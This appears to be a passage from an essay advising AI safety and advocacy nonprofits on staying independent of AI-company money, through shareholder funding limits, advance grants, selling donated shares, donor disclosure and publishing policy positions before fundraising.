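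A small group could copy METR and refuse money from AI companies and their staff. Refusing money from shareholders too would cost far more, since holders of AI shares probably supply more than half of the field's philanthropic money if Moskovitz and Tuna count. A limit is more realistic than a ban, but it could still cut a group's budget sharply. Suppose a group gets $400,000 of its $500,000 budget from holders of AI shares. If it lets them supply at most half of its income, it can accept only $100,000 from them to match its other $100,000, and its budget falls to $200,000. At a limit of a quarter, the budget would be about $133,000. A group might reasonably adopt the limit as a target for three years from now, publish it, and report its progress each year.

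Paying grants in advance also protects recipients. A donor who has already paid for three years can't threaten to stop during that time, and a fall in Anthropic's shares can't shrink the grant. Savings help too. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, but it spent $2.9 million that year and kept working. (Non-profits often record a multi-year grant in the year it is promised, so the fall may look worse than it was.) Few small groups have savings like that, and asking for one large payment may be easier than finding a second donor.

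From spring 2027, Anthropic's employees will be able to offer charities shares as well as cash. A charity that keeps donated shares has its own stake in the company, so it should sell them as soon as they arrive. It should also ask donor-advised funds whether the person recommending a grant works for an AI company, and decide beforehand what to do if a fund won't answer.

Disclosure costs almost nothing. A group can list every donor above a modest amount, with the sum and its share of the budget. It can also ask each large donor whether they hold shares in an AI company, and publish any refusal to answer. It can put a short version of this disclosure on its reports and tell journalists and officials before they ask, which the Sierra Club failed to do with its money from the gas industry.

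The most useful step for an advocacy group may be to choose its policies before looking for money. It can publish what it will campaign for, including at least one rule that would cost its likely donors' companies more than it would cost their competitors, such as legal liability for harm caused by a company's models. Outsiders can then compare that list with what the group does after it receives a grant. A donor who dislikes the list can say no before the group has hired anyone with the money.
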